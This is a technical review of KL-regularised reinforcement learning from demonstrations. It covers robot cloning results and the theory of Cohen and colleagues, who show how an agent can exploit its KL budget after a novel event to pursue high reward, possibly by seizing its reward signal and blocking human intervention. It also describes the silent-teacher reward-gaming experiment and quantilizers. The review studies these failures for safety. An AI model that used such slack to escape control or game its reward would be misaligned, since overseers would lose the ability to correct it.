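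Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a neural-network clone can be most certain in states the demonstrations don't cover. Such a clone usually outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over actions. Training fits both to the expert's actions in the demonstrated states, but the loss contains no term for any other state. On a simulated door-opening task, the variance was small along the expert's paths and close to zero elsewhere, where it kept falling as training continued. The reward came from the task itself, so a faulty reward model can't explain what followed.

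### What false certainty costs

For a single action dimension, let the policy have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the clone $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. The divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean action is 0.3 away from the clone's. The last column below gives the size of the slope of the clone's log-probability at the policy's mean action, $(\mu-\mu_0)/\sigma_0^2$, which measures how strongly the penalty pulls the policy back.

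| Clone's variance | KL (nats) | Pull towards the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 48.3 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 497 | 3,000 |

When the clone has the smallest variance, a policy with the same mean still incurs a penalty of 47 nats because of its own variability, so the penalty also discourages exploration.

In the closed-form solution, if future reward rises with the action at a constant slope $q$, the optimal policy is the clone's Gaussian shifted by $q\sigma_0^2/\beta$. With $q = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is 0.1 when the clone's variance is 0.01, but only 0.001 when it is 0.0001. Reducing the variance a hundredfold therefore shrinks the shift as much as raising $\beta$ a hundredfold. Using one $\beta$ for the whole task makes the constraint tightest in the states where the demonstrations provide the least information.

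The pull toward the clone also disrupts training, because it is part of the gradient of the policy's loss and grows without limit as the clone's variance approaches zero. To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues used a fixed clone whose mean actions earned 60% of the best attainable reward, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, penalties and gradients grew enormously, and learning slowed, became unstable or failed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

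Setting a minimum variance does not solve the problem. All the neural-network clones in the paper's comparisons had a floor of about 0.01 and still made poor references. A floor keeps the numbers manageable, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the clone's guesses in states where those guesses are bad. Rewarding the clone for more random actions did not prevent the variance from collapsing, and averaging several networks prevented it only in some states.

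### A reference whose variance grows away from the data

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts the action in a new state from the demonstrated actions in similar states. It is non-parametric, meaning that it keeps the demonstrations themselves instead of compressing them into a fixed number of weights. A function $k$ measures the similarity of two states. With $S$ for the demonstrated states, the variance in a new state is

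$$\sigma_0^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s,S)\,k(S,S)^{-1}\,k(S,s).$$

(The paper has a plus sign, which would make the variance largest at the demonstrations.) With one demonstration and $k = e^{-d^2/2}$ for states a distance $d$ apart, the variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the expert near the demonstrations and allows more deviation in unfamiliar states, a danger that the next section discusses.

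On three simulated walking and running robots, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, this method learned faster and reached higher rewards than every earlier method tested. The harder tests used a simulated five-fingered hand, 25 demonstrations per task, and a reward only for success. On door opening, the policy succeeded 90% of the time after 100,000 steps of interaction. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many steps, and most of the others learned nothing useful. On turning a pen to a target angle, the method did at least as well as the earlier methods.

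The most convincing experiment changed only the reference policy's variance. Every reference used the Gaussian process's mean actions, which alone open the door about 80% of the time. After RL, policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance, but at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks, including ensembles. A bad estimate of uncertainty thus made the trained policy far worse than the reference it started from.

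More demonstrations narrow the gap between ensembles and the Gaussian process. On one running task, ensembles were competitive with 15 demonstrations but fell behind with one, while the Gaussian process did equally well with either number.

Evaluating the reference takes time proportional to the square of the number of demonstrated steps, and fitting it by the simplest exact method takes time proportional to the cube. A round of training took 16.1 seconds with 1,000 steps and 46.5 seconds with 15,000, compared with 12.0 seconds when the reference was a network. The extra time may be worthwhile when each trial occupies a real robot. But the states in these tasks were short lists of positions and speeds, and Rudner and colleagues leave camera images to later research.

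### How demonstrations reduce the number of trials

The same kind of penalty has a strong theoretical justification in simpler settings. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that cloning an expert and penalising divergence from the clone reduces the number of trials that RL needs. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and $F(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ the penalised objective, with the divergence summed over the steps of an episode. If training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $F$, then

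$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; F(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; F(\pi_E) - \varepsilon \;=\; J(\pi_E) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_0) - \varepsilon.$$

The first step drops a non-negative penalty. The second holds because the best policy scores at least as well on $F$ as the expert. Training penalises the reverse KL, but the divergence left at the end is the forward KL from the expert, which cloning minimises.

With $N$ demonstrations and a finite number of states and actions, this forward KL shrinks roughly like $1/N$, so the developer can raise $\beta$ in proportion to $N$ without weakening the guarantee. A stronger penalty makes the problem easier to solve, and the bound on the number of trials needed falls from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ without demonstrations to order $1/(N\varepsilon^2)$. The bound also contains the factor $H^6S^3A^2$ for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. This factor is about $10^{15}$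 for 20 steps, 100 states and four actions, so the bound shows how demonstrations help but can't be used to predict how many trials a robot will need.

The inequality holds for any reference, even a falsely certain one, so variance collapse can only do harm by increasing one of the two error terms. If the expert sometimes passes through states missing from the demonstrations, a clone that is confidently wrong there makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_0)$ large. If exploding gradients prevent training from finding a good penalised policy, $\varepsilon$ is large.

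The paper's assumptions exclude both. The set of actions is finite, and the clone must give each of them at least some minimum probability. In the simplest case the clone is a table of smoothed counts,

$$\pi_0(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of demonstrations that visit state $s$ at a given step and $N(s,a)$ the number that take action $a$ there. With four actions, a choice that the expert made in all of ten visits gets a probability of 79%, and in a state that no demonstration visits, every action gets 25%. The clone is therefore least certain where it has no data, as the Gaussian process is. With 100 demonstrations, no action can cost more than $\log 104$, or 4.6 nats.

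Without the smoothing, a clone that copies the action frequencies in the demonstrations gives every missing action a probability of zero. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) constructs tasks in which, with fewer than $1/(20\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, the clone at least half the time rules out every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the expert. RL that learns from the clone's own trials can't recover, because the clone never tries the missing action. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the threshold is only five demonstrations, but a robot's demonstrations may visit many states only once or twice.

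Their remedy is to train the policy on the range of experts that could have produced the data. In the tabular case with a uniform prior, averaging over that range gives the smoothed formula above. They also apply the idea to diffusion models, which are a more flexible class of policies than Gaussians. They report faster improvement under RL on simulated and real robots, with no loss of performance before RL begins.

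*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends its result to rewards learned from preferences, using a simplified version of InstructGPT's pipeline in which the clone generates all the trajectories that annotators compare. The number of trials needed is of the same order as before, given enough demonstrations and comparisons.

These conditions are demanding. With Bradley–Terry preferences, the required number of comparisons grows roughly like $e^H$, because annotators almost always prefer the same trajectory when two have very different total rewards, so their verdicts carry little information about the size of the gap. For ten steps, that factor is about 22,000. The expert must also be nearly optimal, and there must be enough demonstrations for cloning alone to come within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Preferences then reduce the shortfall to $\varepsilon$, but they add nothing if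 the expert always takes the same action in the same state, because cloning alone then achieves the same shortfall.

### Searching only among policies that fit the demonstrations

A developer can also impose a hard limit and set its size according to the amount of data. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) does this with a method called BRIDGE. Like DemPref, BRIDGE first uses demonstrations to narrow the options, then uses comparisons to choose among them.

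BRIDGE fits a clone and a model of how actions change the state. It then keeps every policy whose trajectories, as predicted by that model, are close enough to the clone's. The measure of closeness is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories,

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \textstyle\sum_\tau \sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}}\,,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no trajectory in common. The policies that remain form a confidence set. In each round of preference learning, BRIDGE picks two of them about which it is most uncertain, asks for a comparison of their trajectories, and discards policies that can no longer plausibly be the best.

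Because the Hellinger distance has a maximum, a falsely certain clone can do less harm. If two policies differ only after reaching a state that occurs in 1% of runs, their Hellinger distance is at most 0.1, whatever they do there. Under a KL penalty, a single deviation in that state from the narrowest clone in the table above would add about 5 nats to the divergence on average.

Macuglia and colleagues prove that a set with radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, for $n$ demonstrations, contains the expert's policy with a chosen probability. They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total amount by which the policies tried over $T$ rounds fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

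$$\sqrt{T\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\,,$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any state and takes any action there. For a fixed $T$, regret goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. An expert who recovers from a rare mistake once in 10,000 runs makes $\gamma_{\min}$ at most 0.0001, and so weakens the guarantee, even though such recoveries are valuable to a learner.

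The proof also assumes that the expert's policy is the best one, so preferences only resolve the uncertainty left by a limited number of demonstrations. If a better policy exists, adding demonstrations will eventually shrink the set until it excludes that better policy.

The stated radius is far too large to use. In the smallest test, with five states, four actions and eight steps, the radius at 90% confidence stays above 1, the greatest possible distance, until there are more than 100,000 demonstrations. The experiment used two demonstrations, so its radius must have been tuned. Tuning is risky because performance worsened when the radius was small enough to exclude the best policies.

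BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone or preference learning alone in two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot tasks. In one discrete task, the confidence set for preference learning alone was BRIDGE's set of fewer than 50 policies plus enough random policies to make 1,000, so much of BRIDGE's advantage came from how the comparison was set up. The robot tests used copies of the clone with noise added to their weights as candidates, and replaced the Hellinger distance with a simpler distance between average features. They therefore support the idea of filtering policies by their closeness to the clone, but not BRIDGE's guarantee.

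The filter removed far fewer candidate policies when the demonstrations were noisy. With 1,000 clean demonstrations in a grid-navigation task, it kept 8% of the policies. When 10% of the expert's recorded actions were random, it kept 66%, and when 20% were random, it kept 95%.

### Teaching a robot how to fold

In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) tested preference methods on real robot arms that fold clothes using camera images. Their nine tasks covered three garment types with three ways of folding each. For each task, they trained a reference policy on 100 demonstrations of one way of folding. They then adapted it with 60 "winning" demonstrations of a second way, which the user wants, and 60 "losing" demonstrations of the third. The preference labels were therefore on human demonstrations, not on comparisons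 of the robot's own attempts.

The policies are diffusion models, which start from random numbers and remove noise in steps until a sequence of actions remains. The probability of a given sequence is hard to compute, so the methods replace DPO's log-probability ratio with a difference in errors. They add noise $e$ to a recorded sequence and measure

$$u = \|e - \hat e_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|e - \hat e_\theta\|^2,$$

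where $\hat e_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat e_\theta$ are the noise predicted by the frozen reference and by the policy in training. A positive $u$ means that the policy now reconstructs the sequence better than the reference does.

DPO raises $u$ for a winning demonstration relative to a losing one. Relative Preference Optimization (not the RPO described earlier) compares each winning demonstration with all the losing ones in a batch and gives more weight to those with similar camera images. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) raises $u$ for each winning demonstration and lowers it for each losing one, so it needs no pairs. Moletta and colleagues' method, RKO, adds the similarity weights to KTO. Their printed formulas for KTO and RKO have the sign of $u$ reversed, which would train the policy to avoid the preferred fold. The baseline is a diffusion policy trained only on the winning demonstrations,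 starting from a model of a separate folding task.

A score of 1 means the robot completed every step of the preferred fold. Each entry below is the average over three ways of folding, with ten runs of each.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | Tasks where it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 5 of 9 |
| Relative Preference Optimization | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 7 of 9 |
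| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 9 of 9 |

Only RKO beat the baseline across all tasks, although Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods in general did. DPO's overall average was slightly below the baseline's. Scores varied widely between runs, so results for single tasks mean little. Averaged over all nine tasks, RKO's lead of 0.13 over the baseline is between two and three standard errors, while its lead over KTO could easily be due to chance. The baseline also was not trained on the losing demonstrations, so part of RKO's lead over it may come from having more data. With only 20 winning demonstrations on one trouser task, RKO did worst of all.

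Most failures began when the robot reached a state unlike its training data, often after gripping the cloth at a slightly wrong angle. The preference losses compute $u$ only on recorded demonstrations, so they give the policy no direct guidance in such states. Human operators supplied some of that guidance by taking over when an early version of the policy went wrong. These interventions produced 20 of the 60 winning demonstrations for each task.

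## Cohen and colleagues: why closeness to an imitator may not be safe

The robot clones in the previous section made poor references because they were too certain in states that the demonstrations didn't cover. An imitator that is properly uncertain in new situations can be unsafe for a different reason. It gives a little probability to many things the expert would never do, and an agent that maximises reward can exploit that probability. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument, and was published in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

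The argument involves three policies. The developer trusts the expert's policy $\pi_E$ at least to avoid certain disasters. The imitator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ learns from the expert's demonstrations, as an SFT model does. The agent $\pi$ maximises reward while staying within a KL limit of the imitator. The developer wants the agent to stay close to the expert but controls only its distance from the imitator.

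### A coin that never lands heads

Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality, so if the agent is near the imitator and the imitator is near the expert, the agent can't be far from the expert. KL divergence doesn't obey it, as Cohen and colleagues prove with coins. Let the expert be a coin that always lands tails, and the imitator a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. The forward KL from expert to imitator is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. Let the agent be a copy of the imitator, so its divergence from the imitator is zero. The agent sometimes lands heads and the expert never does, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_E)$ is infinite. Making heads rarer brings the forward KL as close to zero as we like, but the agent's divergence from the expert stays infinite.

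The divergence that matters splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_E) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_E(y)}\Big].$$

The developer limits the first part. The second part grows when the agent favours answers that the imitator gives more often than the expert does. Imitation training barely controls this part, because the SFT loss averages over the expert's answers. In the wine example, suppose experts never recommend petrol but the imitator does once in 10,000 answers. This error adds 0.0001 nats to the SFT loss, yet an agent allowed 0.1 nats of divergence from the imitator can recommend petrol 2.2% of the time.

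### Simple behaviour in a new situation

The main theorem shows that even an ideal learner keeps some of these errors, so more training cannot be relied on to remove them all. A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how the expert chooses answers. It gives each one a prior weight, multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the recorded answers, and averages the hypotheses' predictions using the resulting weights. The theorem uses an idealised version called Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program $n$ bits long has a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations, which need shorter programs, start with more weight.

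Suppose all the demonstrations date from before 2030, and one program predicts them well. A second program is identical except for an added instruction to answer every question with "Yes" from 2030 onwards. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so no amount of data from before 2030 can distinguish them. If the added instruction takes 30 bits, the second program's weight stays at about a billionth of the first's.

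An agent can make use of that billionth. Suppose these two programs are the only ones that matter, and the first gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1% for each question. An agent that always says "Yes" from 2030 adds 6.9 nats of KL with its first answer, 6.9 with the second, 6.3 with the third, 0.7 with the fourth, and almost nothing after that. The cost falls because the imitator predicts from the whole history, including the agent's own answers, and every "Yes" is evidence for the second program. The total is $30\log 2$, or 20.8 nats, however many questions follow. (The χ² divergence for the same behaviour would be about a billion.)

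### The theorem on unprecedented events

Always saying "Yes" is simple but probably earns little reward. The theorem instead uses an instruction to search for a policy whose expected utility exceeds some number $v$, and then follow that policy. This instruction is short, even though the policy's behaviour may be complicated and the search may take an extremely long time.

Let $U$ be the utility function that scores the agent's history, and let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and $\xi(h)$ for the probability that the Bayesian predictor gives to the history $h$ so far. The agent uses the same predictor to forecast its observations. For any $v$ below the best achievable value, there is a policy whose expected utility exceeds $v$ and whose KL from the imitator, over all the agent's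 remaining actions, is less than

$$\Delta\log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d.$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for the search. (The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ where its proof multiplies, which gives a looser but still valid bound.) The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection and change it so that, once $E$ has happened, it searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows that policy. The change adds at most $\Delta$ bits, so the new program's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the old one's.
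2. Until now $E$ had never happened, so the two programs made the same predictions about all the data. The ratio of their weights is therefore unchanged.
3. Make the same change to every program. The original weights sum to one, so the changed programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total.
4. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is never more than $\Delta\log 2$, so its average, the KL divergence, isn't either.

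If the developer's KL limit is above this bound, the best policy within the limit must also be worth more than $v$. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility is dangerous, because a capable agent might get it by taking control of its own reward signal and preventing people from intervening. On that assumption, the limit permits a disaster even if no expert would cause one.

The bound does not grow with how long the agent acts after the event, and it does not depend on how careful the experts were. For an agent that adds up its rewards, $K(U)$ is small. The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ appears because the search needs a stopping criterion, and choosing a convenient $v$ keeps this term small. For example, if the history has a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, specifying the product to within 1% takes about 7 bits for the leading digits and 20 for the exponent, plus a little overhead.

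The paper gives no number for $\Delta$, though it matters when setting a limit. Even a very short planner of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, would put the bound at 693 nats. For the bound to fall below 20 nats, $\Delta$ would have to be less than 29 bits. So the theorem doesn't show that a limit of 20 nats over an agent's lifetime would be unsafe, but such a limit would also leave little room for useful learning.

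### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

An agent can behave exactly like the imitator until the first simple event that has no precedent, then use its whole KL budget to act differently. KL adds up over time, and exact imitation uses none of the budget.

More data increases the KL divergence needed to exploit a new event mainly because the simple events have already happened, which makes $K(E)$ larger for those that remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "this is step number $T$". Some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions, and there is always a larger one still to come. Even a number with no pattern takes only about $\log_2 T$ bits to specify, so a history ten times as long increases the required divergence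 by only about 2.3 nats.

The result sets no upper limit on how long the agent must wait for something new. If it is waiting for the step count to reach a power of ten, for example, then after a billion steps it must wait another nine billion. But novelty also comes from the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

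### Total variation distance

Using total variation distance instead can make the problem worse. This distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving 10% of the probability counts as 0.1, whether it goes to a common answer or to one that no expert would give. The best policy within a limit on this distance therefore moves as much probability as it can to whatever scores highest. Cohen and colleagues prove that only optimal actions gain probability, even when the reference is the expert's own policy.

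In the wine example, suppose the reward model gives petrol its mistaken score of 3 and experts never recommend it. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the highest-scoring policy stops recommending hot water and recommends petrol 10% of the time. With a KL limit measured from the experts themselves, the policy would never recommend petrol.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the open language model Mixtral-8x7B, in the version trained only to predict text. The agent writes a teacher's lines in a chat. The unmodified model writes the student's lines and also serves as the imitator. After each student reply, a classifier scores the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The chat ends at 256 tokens.

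Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the penalty prevented the agent from learning at all. So they built a hard limit into the network. The agent has a KL budget for the whole chat and chooses what fraction of the remainder to use on the next token. The network then mixes the agent's preferred distribution with the imitator's to use that amount as nearly as possible. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

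With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and it takes up so few tokens that many silent exchanges can earn more than a few cheerful ones. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, after which staying silent used almost none, much as with "Yes" in the example above. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of it trying.

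GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the agent named first, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Judged to be | 20 nats against imitator | 10 nats against imitator | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3 | 15.3 | 17.7 |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0 | 29.0 | 14.3 |

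The researchers then doubled the length of the chat but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A low average KL per token therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaves much like the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from the imitator. They note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible but not conclusive, because if the teacher were silent in half of the 10-nat agent's chats and in one in 22,000 real ones, that difference alone would imply a divergence of only 4.3 nats. Mixtral's training text probably also includes blank worksheets and script templates, where a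 speaker's name has nothing after it. If so, the imitator may have modelled its data accurately, but the data did not represent a trusted teacher well.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour for a small one-off penalty. But silence would be simple whatever the reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple because it maximises reward. The paper acknowledges this limit.

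### From the ideal imitator to a trained network

Cohen and colleagues defend their use of Solomonoff induction on the grounds that it models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that learning systems should resemble it more as they improve. Solomonoff induction favours simple explanations, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite several studies of a similar bias in large neural networks.

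Solomonoff induction differs from a language model in that it penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. The hypothesis that an expert will suddenly begin to plan perfectly takes few bits, although no real computer could carry out the plan. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can't represent that hypothesis in full. It can represent silence, which may be why the experiment produced silence. This difference should matter less as models become better planners. Networks can also be overconfident in new situations, as the robot clones were. A KL limit would then be too tight, not too loose as the theorem predicts.

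How far the theorem applies also depends on memory. Developers of chat models usually penalise KL separately for each answer, and 10 nats per answer adds up to 10,000 over a thousand answers. If the imitator's context includes all the earlier answers, an agent can spread the KL from switching to a new behaviour over many answers, then keep that behaviour while adding almost no more. If every conversation starts with an empty context, the agent incurs the full KL of the switch each time. The argument therefore applies more strongly to an agent that works on one task for months than to a chatbot that starts afresh with each user.

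In online discussion of the paper, some readers objected to the goal of staying close to human behaviour. They argued that a developer might gladly reward an agent for curing malaria even if no person would take the intermediate steps, and that we can judge unfamiliar outcomes more reliably than we can say which unfamiliar actions are normal. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, conceding that any KL limit that prevents radically inhuman behaviour may also hold back superhuman ability. Another reader compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a summary of the transcript looks normal, as well as checking its tokens. A summary of the silent lessons would probably look odd, but a policy can also write natural paragraphs that lead step by step to a plan for exploiting the reward. A check on summaries would catch that only if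 the plan itself looked unusual.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose a repair in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the expert assigns to it. To select the plausible models, it ranks all its models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the expert to act.

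Suppose that three models of the wine expert remain, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that $\alpha = 0.1$.

| | Home treatment | Dry cleaner | Hot water | Petrol | Asks the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and recommend petrol 1% of the time. The cautious imitator never recommends it, so neither does any agent whose KL divergence from it is finite.

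If the true model of the expert is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does. Replacing the expert's probabilities with smaller ones can only raise the KL, so any limit on the agent's KL from the imitator also holds for its KL from the expert, which avoids the failure in the coin example. The true model is kept forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight.

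The agent may also have to stop and ask, because there may be no policy close to the imitator that avoids asking altogether. In the table, a policy that never asks is at least $-\log 0.85$, or 0.16 nats, from the imitator. When the models share no action, the imitator gives every action zero probability, so the agent can only ask.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, which allows infinitely many questions. For example, if the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. In a toy example, an imitator with 531,441 possible models learned how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked 487 times on average, about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. The proven limit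 on the sum of cubes, assuming equal prior weights, is about $2\times10^{50}$, so it doesn't explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model, because it would have to find every plausible model of the expert, and training a network finds only one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The theory also requires that the collection include the true model, that the developer set $\alpha$ well below the true model's prior weight, which nobody knows, and that an expert remain available to answer queries.

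### Pessimism about reward

Ebtekar and Cohen avoid imitation and make the agent itself cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that a reward of $-L$, a very large loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, a new scheme can improve its rewards only slightly but might bring that loss. With $L = 1{,}000$, an agent that expects 0.8 per step from carrying on would refuse a plan promising 1 per step if it saw more than a 0.02% chance that the plan would lead to $-1{,}000$ per step forever. The open-mindedness that undermined the KL limit now helps the developer, because in a new situation the agent can't rule out the simple hypothesis that rewards collapse.

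The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times to learn from what mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as the best mentor at almost all times, and that its own optimising never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Like Solomonoff induction, the ideal agent cannot be computed. It relies on mentors less over time, but the decline is slow. If the agent gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before it, then under the theorem's schedule it follows a mentor about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

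*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a version of this idea that works with current models. It fine-tunes a reward model to give cautious scores and then trains policies with PPO. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained with the cautious reward model did better without it. A developer who could trust the cautious reward model would not need to keep the policy close to an imitator, but the reward model learned its caution from limited data.

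### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different way to combine imitation with optimisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Her method, a $q$-quantilizer, ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by score and samples from the top fraction $q$. For instance, a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10%. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected hidden harm rises by at most the same factor.

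Suppose the imitator recommends petrol once in 10,000 answers and the reward model scores that answer too highly. A 0.1-quantilizer recommends petrol once in 1,000 answers and home treatment the rest of the time. The KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 0.1$ recommends petrol almost always. The quantilizer has infinite KL divergence from an expert who never recommends petrol, but to keep harm rare, it needs only an imitator that is rarely harmful.

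The limit has to cover the agent's whole course of action. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses each answer separately, a particular sequence of nine answers can become $10^9$ times as likely as before, which is nearly enough to make the billion-to-one switch to "Yes" routine.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies when quantilization gives the best guarantee. Suppose true performance is the stated reward plus a hidden part the developer failed to specify, and the demonstrations lose at most $k$ on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part can only lower performance, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ on it, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

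Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, networks trained to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. They beat full optimisation on all three. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation on a hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car task and on video pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee.

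*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places quantilizers and KL penalties in one family of distance measures. Order 1 is KL, order 2 corresponds to χ², and infinite order corresponds to the quantilizer's cap on probability ratios. The post also gives an example where the cap is too strict. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't do it the way the person does. An AI trained to imitate the person then usually fills in the grid wrongly, and a quantilizer based on it will rarely solve the puzzle unless $q$ is tiny, which gives up most of the protection.
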